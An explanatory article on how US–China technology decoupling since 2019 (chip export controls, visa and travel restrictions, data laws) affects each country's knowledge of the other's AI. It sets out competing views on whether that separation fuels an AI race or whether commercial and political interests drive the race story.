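# How US–China technology decoupling since 2019 affects what each side knows and believes about the other's AI

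## What the two countries have restricted since 2019

Technological decoupling is the deliberate reduction of trade, investment, research and personal ties in technology between the United States and China. Artificial intelligence has been one of its main concerns since 2019. The US government has banned or required licences for sales to China of the chips used to train AI models, put Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist, refused visas to some Chinese researchers and narrowed scientific cooperation between the two governments. The Chinese government has tightened controls on data leaving the country, required some of its leading AI engineers to seek permission before they travel, and kept out American chips that the US government was willing to let companies sell.

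Both governments say these restrictions protect national security and industrial strength. But people in each country also learn what the other is doing through trade, study and joint research. Many analysts now think the restrictions have left the two countries with a poorer understanding of each other's AI, and that each fears the worst, which pushes both to build faster and less carefully. Others think ignorance has little to do with this fear. Some of them say companies and politicians spread it because they benefit from it, while others say the threat is real and the restrictions do more good than harm.

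The separation is partial. *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”* (Bateman, 2022) lists the American measures: export controls (rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers), investment limits, visa bans, financial sanctions, telecommunications licensing and prosecutions. Each has its own legal basis, so Washington can hit two companies hard by entirely different means. SenseTime, which makes face-recognition software, and the radio maker Hytera faced none of the same controls, while the telecommunications company Huawei faced nearly all of both sets. Jon Bateman, a former Defense Department intelligence analyst who wrote the report at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, judged that officials had used most of these powers to a small fraction of their potential. In the foreword, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether the partial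 separation that everyone in Washington favoured meant cutting 15 percent of the ties or 85 percent, and found little agreement.

### How one country learns about another's AI

There are roughly eight ways to learn how good a foreign country's AI is and what its makers want. Only espionage exists solely for that purpose, and the rest are mostly by-products of ordinary science and business.

Joint papers are the most visible channel for exchange. Two laboratories that write a paper together show each other data, code and failed attempts, most of which they leave out of the published text. Students and visiting researchers learn more because they spend months or years inside a laboratory and see what their colleagues take seriously. Student exchange is very uneven. Chinese students in the United States have numbered in the hundreds of thousands, while American students in China have numbered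 around a thousand in recent years. Conferences allow similar exchanges over a few days, mostly in conversations outside the sessions. Companies also open laboratories abroad, where they can hire local scientists and hear what people in the field are discussing. Microsoft opened one in Beijing in 1998, and the Chinese search company Baidu later opened one in Silicon Valley.

Trade and customer contact are underrated sources of information about the other side's AI. A chip supplier knows how many processors its customers want, and often what for. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had, as of October 2026, ordered more than 3 million graphics cards from Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips. The cards were a less powerful, export-compliant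 type, with a combined sticker price above $35 billion. Nvidia's staff can use such an order to estimate how much compute (the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models) the buyers expect to need, well before any outsider can.

Anyone can download, run and examine an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, but users of a closed model can only send it questions and read its answers through a paid service. Open sources include patents, company filings, procurement notices, job advertisements, journals and officials' speeches. Espionage, which includes the use of agents, intercepted messages and stolen files, may reveal what no other source can, but governments keep the results to themselves, so outside scholars cannot check them.

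A downloaded model is good evidence of what Chinese engineers can build, but it is almost no evidence of what the Chinese government plans to do with it. Chip orders indicate the scale of AI development. Each side learns about the other's plans and fears from people and texts, if at all, and people are the hardest source to replace once visits stop.

Governments restrict visits, sales and partnerships mainly to keep know-how in, but nearly all the measures below also reduce what each country learns about the other. Both kinds of knowledge travel with the same people and contracts. A visitor who can report on the state of a laboratory, for example, can also take its methods home.

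### American measures up to 2025

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Several of its best-known cases concerned university scientists whom prosecutors accused of hiding Chinese funding or appointments, rather than of spying, and some of those cases collapsed. The department ended the programme in February 2022. The programme affected joint papers and visiting researchers. It was meant to stop secrets leaving American laboratories, and any loss of American knowledge about Chinese laboratories was a side effect. Bateman cited such campaigns at universities as an example of a defensive measure that can discourage valuable scientific work.

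In May 2019 the Commerce Department added Huawei to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence, citing alleged breaches of American sanctions on Iran. American suppliers lost much of their trade and contact with one of their largest Chinese buyers. The listing also disrupted scientific contact that it did not forbid. Within two weeks the IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes many computing journals, stopped using Huawei employees as peer reviewers out of caution, although export controls do not cover published research. It reversed the decision a few days later, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

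In October 2019 the United States added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek, which specialises in speech recognition, citing their part in the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its research partnership with iFlytek early in 2020. The listing therefore affected corporate research and joint work with universities as well as trade, although its official purpose had nothing to do with information.

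In May 2020 President Trump issued Proclamation 10043, which denies student and exchange visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of drawing on civilian science for the armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt. President Biden kept the proclamation in place. It was meant to restrict the flow of knowledge to China, so that sensitive technology would not reach the Chinese military. It also unintentionally deprived American professors and students of what they would have learned from the people kept out. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would "aggressively" revoke Chinese students' visas, but by August Trump was speaking of admitting 600,000 Chinese students.

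The largest step came in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, began to require licences for the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment for making advanced chips. The purpose, as the law firm Morrison Foerster put it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), was to limit the ability of Chinese companies to obtain the compute that frontier models need, for military and civilian uses alike. (A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far.)

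The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded two thresholds, one for calculating speed and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated fast enough to be useful but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange threshold, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated more slowly but had fast memory. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI processors depend on, and added about 140 organisations to the Entity List.

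These rules weakened two sources of American knowledge about Chinese AI, though that was not their aim. They reduced the trade through which American suppliers saw Chinese demand. They also barred American citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and American engineers who work in Chinese chip plants know what those plants can make.

American AI companies have also restricted access to their models. In July 2024 OpenAI moved to block access from China to the service through which programmers use its models, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership. These limits, which are partly meant to prevent distillation (training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model), make it harder for Chinese researchers to examine American models legally. In January 2025 a Treasury rule took effect that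 restricts American stakes in some Chinese AI companies. It also reduced what Americans learn about Chinese AI companies from the research investors do before buying a stake.

Scientific cooperation between the two governments narrowed next. The US–China Science and Technology Agreement of 1979 was one of the first agreements the countries made after establishing diplomatic relations. It lapsed in August 2024. That December, the two governments signed a new five-year version that covers only basic research between government agencies and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. The agreement has little direct effect on universities, which can write papers together without one. It had mattered mostly as an assurance that such work was welcome. American negotiators wanted to protect technology but also asked for more openness about data, so the new version, unlike the other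 measures in this section, both restricts and encourages the exchange of information.

In March 2025 BIS put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, saying it was developing large AI models and chips for defence purposes. The academy, a non-profit research institute, publishes its models openly and holds an annual conference where prominent foreign scientists have spoken. This made it one of the easier places for Americans to learn what Chinese researchers were thinking. The listing does not forbid attending a conference or reading a paper, but it gives university lawyers a reason to advise against both, an effect BIS did not intend.

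### Chip sales in 2025 and 2026

American chip policy then alternated between tightening and loosening. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, and about three months later it told the company that sales could resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The Biden administration had issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 to set licensing requirements for advanced chips worldwide by country tier and to control exports of some model weights, which are a model's trained parameters. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

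In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a considerably stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule to review applications for the H200 and comparable chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Reuters reported that by May Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

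After that, the obstacle was largely in Beijing. In July, Chinese officials told leading AI companies that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200 chips if each applied for approval and said how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts consulted for Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought that Beijing wanted to ease a temporary bottleneck in training models while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

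Reuters, in the story AsiaOne carried, cites two unnamed people who said about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November. Two weeks later Nvidia disclosed that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the third quarter and was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Even at $20,000 a chip, the Hong Kong stockpile would have cost $12 billion, five times the quarter's sales. Either most of it came in other quarters or through other sellers, or the estimate is too high. Estimates of Chinese companies' compute have to start from figures like these.

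Unofficial trade makes the estimate even harder. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. They were asking more than 20 million for one with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow into China. Nvidia and the US government both know who the customer is when Nvidia sells directly under licence, but quite possibly neither knows when a chip passes through several intermediaries.

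Chinese companies had also been renting American chips in third countries and using them over the internet. In mid-November BIS issued a rule that it said was meant to stop them from getting round existing restrictions in this way (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 of them, far fewer than are in the clusters that train frontier models. Data centres that already serve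 Chinese customers above that level have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The rule is meant to deny compute, and it will reduce customer contact between Chinese companies and foreign data centres. But because a licence application has to name the end user, Washington may learn more about Chinese use of rented chips than it knew when no licence was required.

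On the day the rule took effect, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Both spoke warmly of stable ties, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). At the start of December 2026, Washington permits H200 sales case by case, forbids Blackwell sales and licenses large-scale rental abroad. Beijing has let in thousands of H200s, but most are still in Hong Kong, and Nvidia has stopped sending more. On 3 December, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the smuggling of chips into China.

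### Chinese measures

Beijing began by restricting data. The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, sorts data by its importance to the state and requires official review before the more sensitive kinds leave the country. A revision of the Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, widened the definition of spying from state secrets to any documents, data or materials that bear on national security and interests. Keeping information from foreigners was an explicit purpose of both laws. They affect both open sources and business contact, since a consultant who interviews Chinese engineers for a foreign client can no longer be sure the work is legal.

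The data rules led to limits on foreign access to databases. In spring 2023 CNKI, the main online library of Chinese academic work, suspended foreign subscribers' access to dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks, citing the regulations on sending data abroad. Some providers of company records and financial data also reduced overseas users' access, and foreign analysts of Chinese technology lost sources they had used routinely. It is hard to tell from outside whether Beijing specifically meant to cut off those analysts or the companies were being cautious under vague laws.

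Travel restrictions on people working in AI came later. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. By 2026 some needed official approval to go abroad. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, relayed a September Bloomberg report that this requirement had applied since earlier in the year to top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and the model developer DeepSeek. The report said that for some executives in AI and semiconductors it now extended to spouses and children, even for short trips. Such rules had previously applied mostly to managers of state companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading scholars. Bloomberg's unnamed sources did not describe a general ban. They said the purpose was to keep key technology, expertise and sensitive information from reaching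 the United States.

China now has a published regulation as well as these private instructions. Since 15 September 2026, rules from the State Council, China's cabinet, have let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken controls on technology exports and may endanger its "industrial or technological security". The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes the official purpose as safeguarding "national sovereignty, security, and development interests". In the same article, Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, says that the offences are loosely defined and that outsiders will learn the rules' real scope only from the cases. That uncertainty may be enough to deter an engineer from giving a talk abroad, and it harms conferences, visits and foreign corporate laboratories.

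According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Bloomberg report, Chinese officials grew more worried about losing talent after the American company Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up, for $2 billion. Beijing made Meta undo the purchase and moved to limit American investment in companies with sensitive technology. The summary also mentions an inquiry by China's internet regulator into whether DeepSeek and another developer, Moonshot AI, had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's model Claude. Bloomberg concluded that ambitious researchers may now have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving.

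China has pressed companies to buy domestic chips mainly for industrial reasons, because Beijing does not want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. In 2025 officials discouraged companies from ordering the H20 and other Nvidia products, and in 2026, The Information reported, they wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, the running of finished models. Less contact between Nvidia and its Chinese customers is a by-product. Information was also a concern in July 2025, when the internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 could report its location or be shut down remotely, while members of Congress were proposing tracking features for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such back door.

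The two governments' measures therefore differ in purpose. Most American restrictions target hardware, money or know-how, and an unintended effect is that Americans learn less about Chinese AI. Beijing more often sets out to keep information in. Washington could in principle reduce Americans' loss of knowledge without giving up its purpose, for example by telling universities clearly which contacts remain legal. There is less room for compromise where secrecy is the purpose, as with the travel rules. The difference is only partial, since Proclamation 10043 and the China Initiative were also attempts to stop knowledge from crossing the Pacific, and governments do not always state all their aims.

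### From restriction to race

A misperception is a belief about a rival's capabilities or intentions that differs from the facts. Uncertainty alone is not misperception. An analyst who estimates that between 50,000 and 300,000 H200s are at work in mainland China is uncertain, but is not mistaken if the true figure lies in that range. An analyst who counts the Hong Kong stockpile as already running in Chinese data centres is confident and wrong. Losing a source of information leads fairly directly to uncertainty, but it leads to misperception only if people replace the missing information with something else, such as a worst-case assumption or an old stereotype.

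A country can be right about a rival's AI capabilities and wrong about what the rival intends to do with them, or the reverse. An American tester could measure a Chinese model exactly and still be mistaken about whether Beijing is trying to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A Chinese official could correctly see American chip policy as an attempt to keep a lead but badly misjudge how large the lead is. The restrictions may not damage both kinds of knowledge equally, because models can still be downloaded after the people who built them have stopped travelling.

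Fear can also grow between two countries that understand each other fairly well. In a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950, one state's efforts to defend itself make another state less secure, and the second state responds in a way that alarms the first. Chip controls fit this pattern. Washington presents them as protection against a stronger Chinese military, but many in Beijing see them as an effort to hold China back, and respond by turning to domestic chips and guarding their engineers more closely. Washington then sees the secrecy and the drive for self-reliance as reasons for more controls. This can happen even when neither side wants a conflict and both understand what the other is doing, though mistakes about motive make it worse. Bateman warned in 2022 of such escalatory spirals, and of other governments cutting their dependence to pre-empt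 the next American restriction. Beijing's handling of the H200 looks very much like a pre-emptive cut of this kind.

Race dynamics are the pressure to move faster or spend less on safety because a rival might reach the same goal first. It can affect a government deciding whether to regulate, or a company deciding whether to test a model for another month before release.

Together, these ideas form an argument that restrictions reduce information, which worsens judgement and speeds up the race. For this to be true, the measures must have reduced what each side knows, and not just shifted its sources from conferences and sales offices to downloaded models and espionage. The lost information must have kept judgements accurate, and the resulting errors must tend to make each side more afraid of the other, because a country that underestimates its rival has less reason to hurry. Finally, the people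 who set the pace must be acting on those judgements, so that they would slow down if their judgements were more accurate.

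## The view that separation breeds error and speeds the race

The best-known account of how fear and misjudgement reinforce each other is the spiral model, which the American political scientist Robert Jervis set out in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In this model, two states that would both prefer peace frighten each other into conflict. Jervis contrasted it with a deterrence model, in which the threat is real and weakness invites aggression.

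The spiral adds a misjudgement to the security dilemma. Leaders who arm out of caution know they have no plans to attack, and they assume their neighbour knows it too. When the neighbour arms in reply, they conclude that the neighbour means harm, and they buy more weapons. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later wrote that the difference between arming to attack and arming for defence is clear to those who are arming, but not to anyone else.

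Jervis used psychology to explain why leaders find this hard to stop. People tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe and to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and better planned than it is. A company's commercial decision or a muddle between two ministries can then look like part of a strategy.

Writers who apply the model to decoupling add that contact can interrupt the spiral. An American who has spent a year in a Beijing laboratory may know that most of its staff work on advertising, and a Chinese engineer back from California may know how rarely people at AI companies there think about China. Without such people, each side must judge the other from its hardware purchases and most aggressive speeches. Jervis's account of psychology supports this only in part, because an official who already believes that the rival is hostile can dismiss a friendly visit as a charm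 offensive. Contact therefore probably helps most with people who have not made up their minds.

### Why AI might be an especially bad case

AI is hard to assess from outside. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but not the model being trained inside it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and existing tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments with the same evidence can therefore disagree about which of them is ahead, and in a crisis both might expect to win.

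Civilian and military uses of AI also look alike. The same chips can train a shopping assistant or a system that picks targets, and the same general-purpose model can write software for a bank and for an air force. Before a foreign government can ask whether a chip's owner means to attack or defend, as it would with a tank, it must decide whether the chip is a military capability at all.

Secrecy makes it more tempting to assume the worst about a rival when one kind of mistake seems much worse than the other. Some writers argue that the first state to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, could dominate the world. To an official who believes this, overestimating the rival wastes money but underestimating it could be fatal, so even a small chance that the rival is close will seem to justify hurrying. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which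 advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Rendall and his co-authors judge that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence. If they are right, Americans who fear that China is racing are mistaken about its intentions and could provoke the race they fear.

The same authors mention that ignorance can also calm people. Policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which makes them less likely to attack a rival's AI programme.

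In this argument, fear leads to speed through the belief that if Americans slow down, China will not, so Americans have to run as fast as possible. A speaker describes this belief in the opening clip of the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, and calls it "complete BS". Holders of the spiral view agree that the belief is false or at least unproven, and add that separation helps it persist.

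### When outsiders cannot tell civilian from military

Kot's Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025), gives the most detailed account of how one of these steps might work. It centres on dual-use distinguishability, which is how easily one state can tell another's civilian uses of a technology from its military ones. When distinguishability is low, a peaceful state cannot prove its intentions and an aggressive one can easily hide them. Other states then fear the worst, treat civilian technology as military, and respond by building up their own or cutting off the rival's access to it.

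Earlier writers attributed the difficulty to the technology itself. Kot objects that Washington worries much less about Taiwan's dominance in making advanced chips than about China's progress, although both involve the same kind of chip. The country also matters, because its private companies may have to serve the state and its civilian and military industries may share technology, staff and factories. The more they do, the less a foreign official can trust a civilian buyer to keep the technology in civilian use.

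Kot's thesis tests this by process tracing, which follows a single case through time and looks for evidence of each step between cause and effect. It uses the strictness of American export controls to measure how threatened American officials felt, and predicts that controls will tighten as China's civilian and military sectors, or its companies and its state, seem to grow closer.

In the early 1950s Washington embargoed all trade with China, assuming that anything China bought would eventually help its army. In the 1980s the United States wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union, so it sold China torpedoes, artillery-locating radar and equipment for making shells. It had little reason to distinguish civilian buyers from military ones, because it was willing to sell to both. The distinction began to matter after the Chinese army's killing of protesters in 1989, the Soviet collapse and the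 Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. By then China also had a growing private sector, and American officials thought they could tell the two kinds of buyer apart. From 1996, civilian buyers in China could import computers rated at up to 7,000 units of performance without a licence, and military buyers could import those rated at up to 2,000.

Washington reaffirmed the principle in 2007. Even in 2020, about $22.6 billion of American exports to China were dual-use goods subject to controls, and almost 98 percent of them went without a licence. But under Xi Jinping, Beijing had made military-civil fusion a national strategy, and American officials were adding more and more Chinese companies to the Entity List. By April 2025 the list had 1,065 Chinese names, second only to Russia's 1,083. Listing companies one by one works badly if a new company can take over a blacklisted one's orders. In October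 2022 Washington instead restricted sales of advanced AI chips to all of China.

The sequence fits Kot's theory, but it also fits others. Growing rivalry could have produced both the suspicion of Chinese companies and the controls, and Kot raises the possibility that distinguishability is not a cause in its own right. Because the thesis measures fear by the strictness of the controls, it cannot show independently that fear came first. China's leaders were also already drawing civilian industry into military work in the 1990s and 2000s, while American controls were loosening. Kot attributes the loosening partly to commerce, since European companies would have made any sale that Washington forbade, and partly to a mistake by Western observers, who after the Soviet collapse expected trade to liberalise China and overlooked how much control the party had kept.

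That mistake is a problem for the view that separation breeds error, because Americans made it when contact with China was plentiful and growing. Their error was to be too trusting.

Later events fit Kot's theory poorly. When Washington approved H200 sales to particular Chinese companies, American officials went back to distinguishing among buyers, although no one had suggested that China's civilian and military sectors had become easier to tell apart. How well outsiders can separate the two sectors may help explain why Washington worries, but commercial interests and bargaining with Beijing seem to have more influence on when it tightens or relaxes export controls.

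Low distinguishability is also a different problem from lack of information. An American who had read every contract Alibaba ever signed would still not know what Beijing might demand of the company in a war. More visits and joint papers would settle some suspicions about particular laboratories but leave this uncertainty largely unresolved.

Kot studied only American perceptions, reasoning that China's view of the United States has changed less, but the same logic applies to Chinese perceptions. Kot cites research finding that public and private institutions mix more deeply in American defence innovation than in China's, and that Beijing has treated the American system as both a threat and a model since the late 1990s. Several American AI companies that once refused defence work now welcome it. A Chinese analyst trying to separate such a company's civilian work from its military work has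 much the same difficulty as an American analyst studying Alibaba.

### Four versions of the argument

Simon and Wagner (2025) make the fullest case about lost information in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, a paper on science in general for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. They think Americans lose more than the Chinese do. Chinese scientists can still read American journals, but American scientists lose the joint projects that showed them Chinese advances early, and their Chinese colleagues increasingly publish in Chinese-language journals. Even modest joint projects on earthquakes gave Americans an idea of how China collects data, and those on new materials let them compare techniques. Simon and Wagner warn that without such ties the United States risks "strategic surprise". They also think much American policy rests on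 a badly outdated belief that China advances only by imitation or theft.

People who underestimate a rival have little reason to hurry. Under Simon and Wagner's argument about information, separation therefore speeds the race only indirectly, when a Chinese breakthrough shocks complacent Americans into overreacting. Under their argument about mistrust, it does so directly, through the security dilemma, because American restrictions and China's push for self-reliance each look hostile to the other side. Both errors can occur together, since people can underestimate a country's laboratories and overestimate its malice.

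Simon and Wagner do not blame Washington alone. China began trying to reduce its dependence on foreign technology well before 2019, and some Chinese researchers now choose to avoid American partners because they fear for their careers. Simon and Wagner propose "smart openness", which would continue joint research under clear security rules and demand equal access in return.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, also wants to keep some ties, but mainly so that the United States can win. *To Stay Ahead on AI, the U.S. Needs to Work with China* (2023) reports that more than half of China's best AI undergraduates go to the United States for graduate school, and that over 90 percent of the Chinese undergraduates who go there for a doctorate stay afterwards. Scharre argues that cutting off that flow would hurt America more than China.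 He would also keep Chinese companies dependent on chips made with American technology, which gives Washington the kind of leverage it used against Huawei in 2020. He warned that broad chip controls would speed up China's drive to make its own. Under his approach, Americans would still have to cut ties with military users and with organisations that abuse human rights.

Scharre belongs in this camp more for the policies he favours than for his reasons. He comes closest to the spiral view when he criticises American policymakers for being suspicious of any link between American and Chinese AI researchers. But he does not argue that the lost links make Americans misjudge China, or that the two countries would slow down if they knew more. In an earlier essay (2021), which Kot discusses, Scharre denied that there was an AI arms race in the strict sense, because military spending on AI was far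 too small, but thought that countries might well be racing to adopt AI across their industries.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing starts with the story of a race rather than with separation. Once officials and companies think of AI as a contest, they put speed first, share less and treat even precautions as offensive moves, so secrecy is largely a result of the race. Xiao also points out that supply chains, researchers and open-source communities still connect the two countries despite decoupling. On this account, distrust can deepen even while a good deal of information still passes between them.

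Xiao adds a danger that the other versions mostly leave out. People may be unable to tell an AI failure from an attack, and AI systems act so fast that officials have little time to find out. If a faulty model caused an American power grid to break down, officials who already distrusted China might see sabotage. Xiao proposes small steps, such as technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a channel for reporting AI incidents. These would reduce one kind of misjudgement even if neither country learned anything about the other's best models.

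Analysts made a broader appeal in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (September 2026), warning that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff". Like Xiao, they treat distrust as the central problem. People who hold this view may expect little from more data about the rival's chips, since a government that distrusts the source will distrust the data too.

### Lost information and hostile signals

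These versions claim both that decoupling removes information and that it acts as a hostile signal, which it would do even if each side knew everything about the other's laboratories. A Chinese official who could read every notebook at OpenAI would still notice that the United States refuses to sell China the best chips, and would draw conclusions about American aims. Information can also be lost without a hostile signal. From 2020 until early 2023, China kept most foreign visitors out because of the pandemic, and scientific visits largely stopped.

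The chip controls of October 2022 are the best example of a signal. Kot recounts that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, denied that Washington was seeking to decouple from China, and that Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, said the controls were not meant to stifle China's modernisation. But Gregory Allen, an American analyst, said their purpose was to "choke off China's access to the future of AI", and an industry expert told the *New York Times* that such rules would have looked like an act of war five years earlier. If well-informed Americans read the controls this way, Chinese officials could have read them the same way without being short of information.

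If Washington did want to hold back Chinese AI as a whole, Beijing's alarm was accurate, and no amount of contact would remove it. A hostile signal leads to misperception only when the sender means less harm than the receiver thinks, but it can speed up a race either way.

Some of the evidence for the signal is weaker than it looks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* cites conversations with Chinese experts in Tokyo to suggest that American restrictions are again leading to Chinese progress, this time in AI. This may well be true, but a company that cannot buy foreign chips has to find domestic ones whatever it thinks of American motives. Beijing's reluctance to admit H200s that Washington was willing to sell is better evidence because those chips were available, though a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers would also explain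 it.

The two claims imply different remedies. More visits and shared test results would restore information, but only a change in the restrictions, or a believable explanation of them, would weaken the signal. Washington can also gain information while strengthening the signal. American officials may learn more about the customers from the November 2026 rule on rented chips, but the rule also gives Beijing another reason to think that Washington wants to limit Chinese companies' compute.

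### Where the argument could fail

Counting papers, visas and visits can show whether contact has fallen. The claim that less contact leads to exaggerated fear rests mostly on analogy, usually with the Cold War. In the late 1950s many people in Washington believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. This case fits the argument, because secrecy had produced an overestimate and better information corrected it.

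The comparison with AI is loose, however. AI is harder to judge than missiles because satellites cannot photograph what a model is able to do. But anyone can download many of the best Chinese models, whereas Americans could not buy a Soviet missile and take it apart. This step in the argument would be seriously weakened if American estimates of Chinese AI were about as accurate in 2026 as in 2018, or if most of the errors were underestimates. It would also be weaker if analysts who regularly visit the other country judged it no more accurately than those who never go, though that comparison needs some care because people who choose to visit may have been less fearful to begin with.

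Mistakes about intentions are much harder to establish. Historians had to wait decades for archives to open before they could compare what American and Soviet leaders had feared with what the other side had planned. Evidence that Beijing means to reach AGI first to dominate other countries would count heavily against the spiral model as an explanation of American fear, and evidence that Washington set out to cripple China's economy would do the same for Chinese fear. In either case, the fear would have been justified, and the deterrence model would fit better.

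The weakest step in the argument is the last, that governments and companies would slow down if they knew better. The missile gap supports the earlier steps but not this one. After the photographs showed that the gap did not exist, the Kennedy administration continued its build-up, and the United States eventually had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. American and Chinese AI companies also compete with rivals in their own countries. If they keep the same spending plans and release dates after reassuring news about the foreign rival, fear of that rival does not set their pace.

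## The view that commercial and political interests drive the race story

Some researchers think so many Americans believe in an AI race with China because the belief, though false, is useful to companies and politicians. Companies have invoked the race when they wanted subsidies, military contracts, export rules or lighter regulation, and politicians have invoked it to defend policies they already favoured. If these researchers are right, more visits and joint papers would correct some honest mistakes, but the race story would survive because many people who repeat it have no reason to check it.

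Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, is a leading proponent of this view. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, he calls the US–China race for global dominance largely a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He argues that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West, where many of its promoters stand to gain investment or looser rules. The race to AGI that does exist is mostly between American companies.

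### What the companies asked for

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors developed the argument in *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 working paper. Rendall and colleagues cite it when they write that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. One of the four, a journalist, presented much of the evidence in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. The method is to compare what technology executives have said about China in advertisements, testimony and policy papers with what they wanted from the government and what they got.

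Companies first used the race story to oppose regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He warned that if Congress restricted innovation in areas such as face recognition, Americans would fall behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made AI companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to the website, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

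Military contractors used the same warning to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In January 2025, the day after attending President Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan. The next month, Palantir's technology chief told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China" (Povolny, 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*).

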